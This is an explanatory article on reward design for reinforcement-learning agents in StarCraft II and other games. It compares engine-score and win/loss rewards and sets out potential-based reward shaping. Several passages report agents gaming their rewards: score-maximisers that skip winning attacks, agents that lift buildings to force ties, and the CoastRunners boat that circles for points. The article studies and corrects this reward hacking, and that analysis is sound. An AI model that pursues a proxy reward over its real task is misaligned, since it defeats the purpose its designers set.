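# Reward design for agents in competitive games: in-game score, win or loss, and final ranking

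## Rewards, opponents and hidden information in competitive games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Competitive games are among its main testing grounds, from chess, Go and poker to fast video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2. A game comes with rules, an opponent and a way to decide the winner, but the agent's designer chooses the reward. The designer can reward the agent for winning, for gaining points during play, for particular events such as the death of an enemy unit, or for finishing high among several players. The agent learns to maximize the chosen reward, even if doing so doesn't win the game.

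StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, is convenient for studying the choice of reward. In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), software that lets programs play the game. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) described the release and offered researchers two rewards to train on, the game engine's score and the final result.

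### A one-against-one game of StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players start at different places on a map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on buildings that produce an army. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, pointed out that beating the opponent is the objective, while gathering and building are sub-goals the player has to balance along the way. For example, spending minerals on an extra worker brings in more minerals later but leaves the player with fewer soldiers now.

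StarCraft II is played in real time. At the "fast" setting, the engine updates the game 22.4 times a second, and the SC2LE agents acted once every eight updates, or about 180 times a minute. Games last from a few minutes to an hour. In a ten-minute game, an agent makes about 1,800 decisions, each a choice among roughly 100 million possible actions.

Fog of war covers everything beyond the sight range of each player's own units and structures. In Blizzard's *Game Guide*, Nebu writes that unexplored ground is dark, while ground the player has explored but no longer watches is grey. Terrain and structures show through the grey, but enemy troop movements and new buildings do not. To find out whether an attack is coming, a player has to send a unit to look, and the scout's information starts to become outdated as soon as the scout leaves or dies.

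Game theorists call this an imperfect-information game, where a player may not know the true state of the world. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses a formal definition in which a player chooses actions based on everything that player has observed and done so far, not on the state itself. Two quite different enemy armies in the fog can look identical to a player, who then has to respond to both in the same way.

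### The terms of reinforcement learning

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. For a StarCraft agent, it is usually a neural network that maps observations to a probability for each available action, such as training another worker or sending one to scout. Sutton and Barto observe in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. The reward matters because training uses it to change the policy.

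A *reward* is a single number that the agent receives at each time step. SC2LE's outcome reward is 0 at every step until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. SC2LE's alternative reward is the change in the "Blizzard score", a running total of what a player has gathered, researched and built. Mining minerals gives a positive reward, and losing a building gives a negative one. This reward is much *denser*, meaning that it gives feedback more often.

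Training aims to maximise not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come. Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Its effect in a long game is severe. If γ is 0.99 and the win arrives 1,800 decisions from now, the +1 is worth about 0.00000001 today. At 0.999 it is worth about 0.16. Discounting also alters what the agent prefers: an early win beats a late one, and a late loss beats an early one, so an agent in a hopeless position gains by stalling. With γ at 1 these preferences disappear, and a win after fifty minutes counts as much as a win after five. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft II agent, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent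 reinforcement learning*, left the discount out on the ground that winning was the true goal.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of determining which earlier actions caused a later reward. With an undiscounted outcome reward, the return at every step of a won game is +1, whether the agent made a well-timed attack or sent a worker the wrong way. The agent can distinguish good actions from bad ones only over many games.

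A *value function* makes this easier by estimating the return that the agent can expect from its present situation if it keeps following its policy. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic, the algorithm behind the SC2LE agents, pushes the policy towards an action in proportion to the return minus this estimate. If the agent goes on to win, for a return of +1, the push is 0.4 with an estimate of +0.6 and 1.5 with an estimate of −0.5, because the win was then less expected. The algorithm can also learn before the game ends. In SC2LE it updated the policy after every 40 decisions, about 13 seconds of play, using the value estimate at that point in place of the return from the rest of the game. If an agent loses its army in those seconds, its estimate falls, and the actions that led to the loss become less likely although no reward has arrived yet.

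The scheme depends on accurate estimates, which are hard to make in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues also trained networks on 800,000 human games to predict the winner from a single moment of play. In the first two minutes, the predictions were no better than chance. By the fifteenth minute, they were right 65% of the time. The networks were given only the information visible to the player, so a losing position could look like a winning one when the opponent's army was hidden.

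*Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best, to find out whether they are. The AlphaStar researchers give the example of a StarCraft policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, its results get worse, so ordinary trial and error steers it away from aircraft, even though skilled use of them might win more games. Reaching that skill by chance would take a precise sequence of thousands of steps.

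A reward is *zero-sum* if one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. SC2LE's outcome reward is zero-sum because the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a tie. The Blizzard score is not zero-sum, because it counts only a player's own holdings. Two players who keep mining and never attack each other both score well, but neither gets any closer to winning.

### What the designer pays for, and whom the agent plays

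Accounts of game-playing agents often conflate the choice of reward with the choice of opponent. The opponent may be a script, a frozen earlier copy of the agent, or a rival that is still learning. StarCraft II, for example, includes a scripted opponent that follows handwritten rules. It has ten difficulty levels, and at the top three it cheats by taking extra resources or seeing more of the map than a player should.

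Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which includes the opponent's moves. An agent that maximises its win rate against a scripted opponent is looking for a *best response*, the policy that does best against that one opponent. The environment stays fixed in that case, but it changes during training if the opponent is also learning, so a policy that won last week may lose this week under the same reward.

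Designers can vary an agent's reward and its training opponents independently. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared training opponents in a four-player card game. Within a fixed training budget, agents that played against their own current policy became stronger than agents that played against saved earlier copies or fixed opponents.

Existing systems cover all four combinations of reward (in-game score or game outcome) and opponent (scripted or learning). SC2LE offers both rewards against a scripted opponent. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, as learning from dense, hand-designed rewards while playing against its current and past versions. The paper's own agent plays Generals.io, a simpler strategy game that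 also has fog of war. This agent received a reward only at the end of each game, either +1 or −1, and always played against its own current policy.

| | Scripted opponent | Learning opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Score or in-game events** | SC2LE agents on the Blizzard score | OpenAI Five (Dota 2) |
| **Win or loss** | SC2LE agents on the outcome reward | AlphaStar (StarCraft II); the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues |

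AlphaStar does not quite fit its cell in the table. Its main reward was the match result, but the researchers started it from a policy that imitated human players, penalised it for drifting from that policy, and sometimes gave it extra reward for following a human build order.

The choice of reward and the choice of opponent are separate decisions, but they interact. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that a win/loss reward worked about as well as a handcrafted one against weak levels of the built-in opponent, but relatively poorly at level 7. A result for a reward therefore holds for the opponents it was tested against and may not hold for others.

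### What the agent trains on, and how people judge it

A third choice is the evaluation measure, which researchers apply after training and which need not match the reward. An agent trained on score but evaluated by wins may look much worse than its training curve suggests. In the same 2018 experiments, agents trained on the Blizzard score against an easy opponent sometimes passed up the chance to attack the enemy base while they worked on raising the score. Such an agent is improving as measured by score, even though it is missing its best opportunity to win.

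The opponents can change between training and evaluation too. AlphaStar trained against other agents, and its developers then entered it anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking system, where it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Straka and colleagues trained their agent only against itself and evaluated it on a public ladder, where it came first in ten consecutive weekly standings. AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net did not know whom they were facing, and the researchers noted that the ladder test did not directly measure how well the agent would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

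Some systems are trained without any game reward. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recorded games to predict what a player will see five seconds ahead. This model learned from prediction errors rather than from wins, and a language model used the forecasts to revise its moves. The researchers still judged the whole system by win rate against the built-in opponent, and reported gains of 30%, 15% and 30% at levels 5, 6 and 7.

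### The plan in the 2017 release

The SC2LE paper says that rewards in the first release come from the engine's score in games against the built-in opponent, and that in future releases the final win or loss in multi-player games will decide how agents rank. According to the body of the paper, however, the first release already included a reward for the outcome alongside the score. Vinyals and colleagues call the win, tie or loss "the real reward that we care about" and say the score "correlates to some extent with winning or losing".

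The plan changes both what the agent is rewarded for, from score to outcome, and whom it faces, from the built-in opponent to opponents in multi-player games. The first release allowed full games only against the built-in opponent and left self-play as a possibility for later. "Ranked" refers to evaluation, since agents could be ranked by wins whatever they had trained on. "Multi-player" is ambiguous. The paper concentrates on one-against-one play, so the term probably means games against other agents or people rather than contests among three or more, where finishing second would be worth something.

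DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league of human play, with all three StarCraft II races. AlphaStar learned from wins and losses against opponents that were also learning, and its ranking came from games against people. It also had human replays to imitate, a much larger network and far more computing power than the 2017 agents, which had not won any games against the easiest built-in opponent with either reward. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two systems doesn't show how much the reward contributed. The comparison within the 2017 paper is more useful for that purpose because the same networks played the same opponent on the same map, once rewarded for score and once for the result.

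## What agents learn from StarCraft II's engine score

The Blizzard score is the number each player sees on the victory screen at the end of a StarCraft II game. It is an obvious first choice for a dense reward because the engine already computes it throughout the game, and the designer doesn't have to decide what a soldier or a building is worth.

### What the score counts

Vinyals and colleagues define the score as the sum of a player's current resources, researched upgrades, and units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Upgrades are lasting improvements, such as stronger weapons.

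Mining adds to this total and losses reduce it, while spending leaves it unchanged. Suppose a barracks, a building that trains soldiers, costs 150 minerals. When the player orders one, the minerals in hand fall by 150 and the value of buildings under construction rises by 150, so the total stays the same. The total falls only if the enemy destroys the barracks.

docs.rs' *sc2 0.2.0*, the documentation of a third-party library for the game's programming interface, gives nearly the same sum but does not mention upgrades. If the engine did leave them out, researching one would lower the score by its price. The library also lists the value of the enemy units and structures that a player has destroyed, in separate fields outside the total.

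A player who destroys an enemy building worth 400 points gains nothing in score, although the opponent's score falls by 400. The score is therefore not zero-sum, but a designer could make it so by subtracting the opponent's score from the player's own. Destroying that building would then earn as much as mining 400 minerals.

### From score to reward

An agent trained on the Blizzard score receives the change in score at each step:

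Rₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁

Without discounting, the rewards over a game of n steps add up to

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ − S₀

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The return is the final score minus the starting score. And since mining raises the score, losses lower it and spending does neither, the return also equals everything the player mined minus the value of everything the player lost. (Potential-based shaping pays differences of the same form, but adds them to the game's own reward. Here the change in score is the whole reward.)

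The table shows three invented games. In each, the player starts with a base and workers worth 1,000. In the first game, the player mines 500 minerals a minute, spends them on soldiers and wins after six minutes, having lost soldiers worth 600. In the second, the player mines 300 minerals a minute, neither side attacks, and the game ends in a tie after 30 minutes. The third game is the same for 29 minutes, and then the player loses the entire base.

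| Invented game | Mined | Lost | Return on score | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win after 6 minutes | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 | +1 |
| Tie after 30 minutes of mining | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Defeat after 29 minutes of mining | 8,700 | 1,000 | 7,700 | −1 |

The quick win earns the least, and even the late defeat earns three times as much, because a win ends the game and the income with it. According to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (Opanowicz, 2021), a StarCraft II game is a draw when for about six minutes neither side builds or destroys a structure or collects resources. This rule would not stop the second player, because steady mining keeps the game going.

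Soldiers have a low value for the same reason. Buying them doesn't change the score, but an enemy can kill them and can't destroy unspent minerals. An army raises the return only by preventing larger losses or by protecting places to mine. Workers are a much better purchase because buying them doesn't change the score either, and they bring in more minerals for the rest of the game.

The score gives no points for scouting. A worker sent to scout the enemy base stops mining, and its death lowers the score. Scouting may help the player prepare for an attack and lose fewer buildings, but the agent would have to learn that connection from a difference in losses several minutes later.

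Discounting further reduces such delayed benefits. *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft II* (Alghanem and P G, 2018), a small project at Carnegie Mellon University, used a discount factor of 0.99 for an agent that made about three decisions a second. At that rate, minerals that arrive in half a minute count for roughly 40% of their value, and those that arrive in five minutes for about a hundredth of one percent. A second base may take minutes to bring in anything, so the agent has hardly any reason to build one, even though doing so would raise the final score.

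### Both rewards in the full game

Vinyals and colleagues trained some agents on the score and others on the outcome, in otherwise identical experiments. The agents played Terran, one of the game's three races, against the easiest built-in opponent, which also played Terran. The map was Abyssal Reef, which is also used in ranked and professional matches. A game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie.

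The researchers tried three networks. The first was adapted from a network that had worked well on Atari games. It condenses the screen into a list of numbers before choosing an action, which loses much of the information about where things are. That is a handicap in StarCraft II, where most commands need a point on the map. The second network, FullyConv, keeps the screen's grid through every layer and picks the point to click directly from it. The third adds a memory to FullyConv so that the agent can use what it saw earlier.

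Each method went through 100 experiments with randomly drawn hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of each update to the network. Every run lasted 600 million decisions, which is nearly seven years of play at the fast setting and more than 100,000 games, even if every game lasted the full half hour.

None of the agents learned to win, with either reward. What they did instead depended on the reward.

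With the outcome reward, most agents lost. An agent that loses every game always gets −1, so its value function soon predicts −1 in every situation. The difference between the return and the prediction then shrinks to zero, leaving the algorithm no signal to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The most successful agent, a FullyConv network without memory, played Terran, a race whose buildings can fly, and avoided many losses by moving its buildings out of range. The easiest built-in opponent had trouble destroying them all, so many games reached the time limit and counted as ties.

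Lifting its buildings into the air raised the agent's outcome reward from −1 for a loss to 0 for a tie, but Terran buildings cannot train soldiers while airborne. To get from a tie to a win, the agent would have had to keep its buildings on the ground and lose games again while it learned to fight.

Most agents trained on the Blizzard score learned to keep their workers mining, as they were at the start of the game, and built no further units or structures. In their announcement of the release, Vinyals and colleagues showed an agent early in training that failed to keep its workers mining, a task people find trivial. An untrained agent issues haphazard commands, some of which pull workers off the minerals. Within seconds, the score is lower than if they had kept mining, so the agent learns to leave them alone.

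Neither reward produced any wins, but the two led to different behaviour. One produced an agent that avoided defeat without building an economy, and the other produced agents that kept a small economy running but had no means of winning.

### A comparison among agents that could win

*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, by a group at Nanjing University, compares rewards for agents that did learn to beat the built-in opponent. The agent played Protoss, another of the three races, against Terran. The group made the game easier to learn by using a small map and a 15-minute limit, and by restricting the agent to two kinds of soldier and one base.

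The most important simplification was that the agent chose among macro-actions, short sequences of commands that the researchers had extracted from replays of expert games, instead of individual clicks. In one common sequence, the player selects a worker, orders it to build a pylon (a basic Protoss building) and sends it back to the minerals. Every eight seconds, a controller network decided whether to manage the base or the fighting, and a specialised network then chose an action every second. A 15-minute game required about 900 action choices, compared with roughly 2,500 at the pace of the 2017 agents.

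The researchers trained this system on three rewards: the outcome, the Blizzard score, and a mixture they designed. At the end of the game, the mixture gave a reward based on winning or losing, with a penalty for time. During the game, it gave rewards based on the numbers of units and buildings, such as workers, pylons and soldiers, with separate rewards for the base network and the battle network.

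The mixture outperformed the outcome reward at level 7. The missed attacks under the Blizzard score came from a separate test at level 2, where the score and the win rate did not rise in proportion. Because the tests used different levels, they do not compare all three rewards against the same opponent. But the outcome reward worked well at low levels, so it was probably a better choice than the score at level 2.

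Because of how the score is defined, an agent can score well without winning. Suppose the enemy's soldiers are away from their base. Attacking now might win the game, but it risks the agent's own soldiers, and destroying the enemy's buildings adds nothing to the agent's score. Waiting is safe, and the score keeps rising as the agent collects minerals. Meanwhile the enemy rebuilds and the agent loses its chance, but the score doesn't reflect that loss.

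The Nanjing group reports that the mismatch was worst at low difficulty levels but does not explain why. A likely reason is that a weak opponent rarely punishes an agent for staying in its base. Opanowicz notes that the easiest built-in opponent avoids building large armies. A stronger opponent attacks in force, so an agent needs an army to protect what it has built, and that army also helps it win. If this explanation is right, the Blizzard score is a better guide to winning when the opponent is dangerous.

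The Nanjing group also tried a version of the mixture that used the engine's more detailed records. They rewarded the base network according to the idle time of workers and production buildings and the total value of units and structures. They rewarded the battle network for the value of the enemy units and structures it destroyed, which the Blizzard score leaves out. Combined with the final result, these figures worked only slightly worse than the group's best reward. The engine's records therefore contained useful information for training an agent to win.

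### What the score is good for

The Blizzard score is more practical than the mixture because it requires no design work and works for all three races without changes. The Nanjing group had to decide which units and buildings to reward and how to divide the rewards between two networks, and another race or map might need different choices.

The score also gives an agent feedback on a mistake, such as sending its workers the wrong way, within seconds instead of at the end of the game. The 2017 agents learned the small but necessary skill of keeping their workers mining through this quick feedback.

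The score is somewhat correlated with winning. A player with more income can build a larger army, and a losing player's score falls as buildings are destroyed. The correlation is strongest among people who are trying to win, because they spend their minerals on soldiers and use them. But an agent trained on the score looks for whatever raises it, including ways of playing that no one who wanted to win would choose.

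*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which learning systems surprised their developers, describes the same problem in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The player must bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. Hardly any agent does this, so a reward for it alone gives no usable signal, and researchers commonly train on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

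The score can mislead researchers as well as agents. Alghanem and P G trained on the full game for 18,000 games and reported a highest score of 6,750, but no win rate. That score could come from a win, a tie after prolonged mining, or a defeat with plenty of unspent minerals.

### Reward, exploration or network

The Blizzard score cannot fully explain why agents in the 2017 experiment did little except mine. Building workers increases income without lowering the score, so an agent that maximised the score would have built as many as it could use. The 2017 agents mostly built none, so they did badly even on the score they were trained to maximise.

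SC2LE's mini-games, which are small scenarios with their own rewards, help to separate the causes. Two of them concern the economy. In CollectMineralsAndGas, the agent receives a reward for the total resources it gathers in a fixed time, which is what the Blizzard score would measure if nothing were destroyed. In BuildMarines, it receives a reward for each marine (a basic Terran soldier) it builds, and it must first train workers, collect minerals and put up two kinds of building. Both rewards match the task, so a mismatch between reward and task can't explain an agent's failure in these mini-games.

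In CollectMineralsAndGas, only the best FullyConv agent from 2017 learned to train more workers and send them to mine. The other 2017 agents never raised their initial income, as in the full game. In BuildMarines, the best trained network averaged 6 marines, while a professional player made 133. Random search did slightly better than the trained networks, with 8. The researchers generated many networks with random settings, let each play 20 games and kept the best, which involves no learning in the usual sense.

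In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) trained new agents on the same mini-games. They mainly studied a "relational" network, which compares every part of the screen with every other part, but they also trained a control agent without that component. Both agents had a memory, larger networks than the 2017 agents, and a different learning algorithm that gathered experience from 100 copies of the game at once.

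| Average score | CollectMineralsAndGas | BuildMarines |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 | under 1 |
| Random search | 2,318 | 8 |
| Best trained agent of Vinyals and colleagues | 3,978 | 6 |
| Control agent of Zambaldi and colleagues | 5,055 | 120 |
| Relational agent of Zambaldi and colleagues | 4,906 | 123 |
| Professional player | 7,566 | 133 |

In BuildMarines the average rose from 6 to about 120 with no change to the reward. The control agent did nearly as well as the relational one, so most of the gain came from the features they shared. Zambaldi and colleagues changed several of these features at once, and their results do not show how much each contributed. They describe memory as critical, because an agent that has ordered a soldier along a path cannot see the order in the next image and, without memory, tends to give it again. In CollectMineralsAndGas even the new agents reached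 only two thirds of the professional's total, so learning to expand an economy remained difficult even when the agents were rewarded for it.

Much of the difficulty comes from exploration. To benefit from a new worker, an agent has to select its main building, order the worker, and later select that worker and send it to the minerals. The early steps bring no reward, and a mistake may interrupt workers that are already mining. A worker ordered during one of the 2017 agents' 13-second update intervals would have mined little or nothing by the end of the interval, so the agent could learn of its benefit only through the value estimate. When an agent leaves everything alone, most small changes to its behavior make its results worse, although a longer sequence of changes would make them much better.

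This was harder because the 2017 networks chose the command and the place to click independently of each other. Suppose a network is undecided between building on open ground and sending a worker to a mineral patch, and gives each command and each place a probability of one half. Half of its commands will go to the wrong place, such as an order to build on top of the minerals. The network can avoid these mistakes only by committing to one of the two commands. Vinyals and colleagues pointed out that a network could choose the command first and the place afterwards, but kept the simpler version for their baselines.

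Later work suggests that poor exploration was also the main problem for the 2017 agents trained on the game's outcome. The same reward produced good results at low levels once the Nanjing group let its agent choose among macro-actions. To the group's surprise, a single network with macro-actions did almost as well there as the full two-layer system. Opanowicz first trained a network to imitate about 18,000 human games, then improved it by reinforcement learning with the game result as the main part of the reward. This took around ten days on one graphics card, and the agent won games against several of the built-in opponents. An agent that starts from human play can already build an army and attack, so it wins some games and loses others, and the outcome reward can distinguish between them.

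Neither result fully isolates the effect of exploration, because the Nanjing group also used a smaller map, another race and a different learning algorithm, and Opanowicz used a different network. In *Two-Bridge*, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) still call the full game impractical for research on a limited computing budget, because its enormous range of situations and actions makes rewards sparse and noisy. They built a smaller scenario without an economy or fog of war.

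The reward is a better explanation for the missed attacks at level 2 than weak exploration, since attacking risked soldiers and earned nothing. For that test, the Nanjing group used a battle network with only three commands: attack a position, retreat to a position, or do nothing. The agent could launch an attack without having to discover a long sequence of clicks, and agents of the same general design learned to win at low levels with the other rewards.

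Better exploration would therefore stop the 2017 agents from being passive, but it would not make them play to win. An excellent score-maximiser would train dozens of workers, take over new mineral fields and defend them. It might also attack, since a crippled opponent cannot destroy anything. But it would have a reason to leave one enemy building standing and keep mining until time ran out. No one has reported a StarCraft agent that does this with the Blizzard score, but Dharna and colleagues describe similar behaviour in an agent trained on points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it caught fire and hit other boats as it did so. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

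## Intermediate rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

The boat in CoastRunners could keep circling because it gained points at every target and lost none between targets. Researchers had met the same problem in the 1990s with *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that a designer adds during a task to speed up learning. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal was rewarded for getting closer but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that such bugs come from the form of the shaping rewards, and identified a form that avoids them.

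The designer first chooses a *potential*, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the game. It could be a score, the distance to a goal with a minus sign, or a guess at the chance of winning. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives, on top of the game's own reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. Without discounting, an agent that circles back to where it started has gained exactly nothing from F.

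Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever Φ the designer picks. They also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one game. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer would have to check this against how that game works.

### Why the payments cancel

The proof is the same kind of sum that turned the changes in StarCraft II's engine score into the final score minus the starting score. Take a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … , sₙ. The discounted shaping payments are

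[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As before, all the terms between the first and the last cancel. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't make one policy better than another. The final potential can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions affect which state the game ends in.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should take the second exit. With shaping and no discounting, the first is worth 1,000 and the second 110, so the agent takes the first instead. It makes the same mistake at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

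Setting Φ to zero in whatever state the game ends fixes this problem. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(sₙ₋₁), so shaping shifts every game's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whether the potential rose or fell during the game. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had proposed in earlier work, only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the exits can also differ in potential.

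The argument holds despite chance and the opponent's moves, because the shift is the same however the game unfolds, and so is the average shift. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that shaping preserves the ordering of all policies, not just which one is best, even if the potential is wrong.

A good potential can shorten the wait for useful feedback. In the shaped game, the value of a state is its original value minus Φ. If Φ equalled the value under optimal play, this difference would be zero in every state when the agent plays optimally. The best action would then bring an average reward of zero at every step, and any worse action would bring a negative average reward, so the agent could learn each move from its immediate reward. Nobody has such a Φ for StarCraft, and having one would make training unnecessary.

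### Correcting the StarCraft score

Without discounting, the engine-score reward in SC2LE already has the form of F, with Φ equal to the score. It still led agents to mine rather than win, because the design does not meet the theorem's conditions. The final score is not subtracted when the game ends, and there is no win/loss reward for the shaping to supplement.

Both can be repaired in the three invented games from the previous section, where the player starts with a base and workers worth 1,000. Φ is the score divided by 1,000, which keeps the numbers on a similar scale to the outcome reward.

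| Invented game | Changes in Φ during play | Final Φ paid back | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win after 6 minutes | +2.4 | −3.4 | +1 | 0 |
| Tie after 30 minutes of mining | +9.0 | −10.0 | 0 | −1 |
| Defeat after 29 minutes of mining | +7.7 | −8.7 | −1 | −2 |

The win now comes first, the tie second and the defeat last, each one point apart, as under the outcome reward alone. The half hour of mining has no effect on the total. Each total is the outcome reward minus the starting potential, which is one point.

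The designer needs to make both corrections. If the designer adds the outcome reward but lets the agent keep its final score, the totals are 3.4 for the win, 9.0 for the tie and 6.7 for the defeat, so mining still earns the most reward. If the designer cancels the final score but leaves out the outcome reward, all three games total −1 and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

Discounted training needs a third correction. The plain change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), exceeds F by (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent rewarded for the plain change gets a bonus of 1% of its score at every decision, just for holding that score. The correct formula removes this bonus, but it can give the agent negative rewards at every decision even while it plays well. For example, a player with a score of 5,000 who mines 500 minerals a minute, at 180 decisions a minute, receives about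 −47 points per decision. If the workers stand idle, the player receives −50, so mining is still better by the right amount.

In the table, the amounts subtracted at the end of the game range from 3.4 to 10, while the rewards for the outcome differ by at most 2. Until the agent's value function can predict the subtraction accurately, it makes the result of the game hard to detect in the reward. Dividing the score by 100,000 instead of 1,000 would make the subtraction small, but it would also shrink the reward for each mineral.

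### More than one learner

A single optimal policy exists only if the opponent stays fixed. When several players are choosing policies, theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium if both pick each move with probability one third.

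Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. If the policies of all players but one are held fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-player problem, in which shaping shifts the return of every policy by −Φ(s₀). A policy is therefore a best response to the others after shaping exactly when it was one before. Since an equilibrium is a set of policies that are best responses to each other, the equilibria stay the same, however many players receive shaping rewards.

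Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same result. They added that each player may have its own potential and that, as with one player, any added reward of another form changes the equilibria of some game. In StarCraft, each player could therefore use its own score as its potential. Two players who mine in peace would both collect positive rewards for a while, as they would under the non-zero-sum engine score. But both would lose all of these rewards at the end, and the sum of their returns would be a constant that neither could influence.

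Setting the final potential to zero matters here too, because Grześ shows that a non-zero final potential can create a new equilibrium. His example is a small game that Devlin and Kudenko had used for their experiments. Two agents each have two actions. The first agent's opening move takes them either to a safe branch, worth +9, or to a branch where both must act again. There they receive +10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could have chosen the safe branch. But if the game ends in the mismatched state and that state keeps a potential of more than 20, a mismatch becomes worth more than a match, and the agents have no reason to avoid it.

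Devlin and Kudenko tested potentials that do cancel. They trained pairs of agents for 100,000 games by Q-learning, which keeps an estimated return for each action in each state, and repeated every experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents settled on matching, the best equilibrium, 72% of the time. This increased to 100% with potentials that rose along the route to a match. When the potentials rose towards a mismatch, the agents never settled on matching and took the safe branch instead.

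Consistent with the theorem, the agents did not settle on a mismatch even with the misleading potentials. They did learn to mismatch when given rewards without the potential form: 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch, with no later deduction. From that branch onward, a mismatch was worth 30 in total, against 20 for a match and 9 for safety.

The theorem limits where learning can settle, but does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko explain how shaping affects this by extending an earlier result for single agents, which showed that Q-learning with shaping behaves the same as Q-learning that starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. A lone agent that explores enough will eventually correct bad initial estimates. But when two agents learn together, their early choices determine what each experiences of the other, so an agent that avoids the risky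 branch early on may never find out that its partner has learned to match.

The danger is smaller in one-against-one StarCraft because, as Lu and colleagues note, all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoff, so the players can't get stuck in an inferior one. Team games and contests among three or more players may have inferior equilibria. The theorem doesn't guarantee that self-play will reach an equilibrium in any of these games, or how long it will take. Potentials can greatly speed up or slow down learning. In the matching game, agents with misleading potentials settled after 10,000 games and unshaped agents after 29,000, but the faster group had settled for the safe branch. The effect of shaping on speed in a large game has to be measured by experiment, and Straka and colleagues compared shaped with unshaped training in Generals.io.

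### Hidden information, time limits and unfinished training

In a game with fog of war, the designer can base Φ on information the player can't see. For example, Φ could be the player's score minus the opponent's, which the engine can supply during training. The intermediate rewards still cancel in every game, so the best policy for a player with a limited view doesn't change. But the rewards become noisier. When the opponent mines out of sight, the agent loses reward for something it neither saw nor caused, and its value function cannot predict the loss from visible information. The designer also has to keep the reward out of the policy's inputs. Otherwise the agent would come to rely on sudden drops in reward to infer what the opponent is doing, and it won't have that information in a real match.

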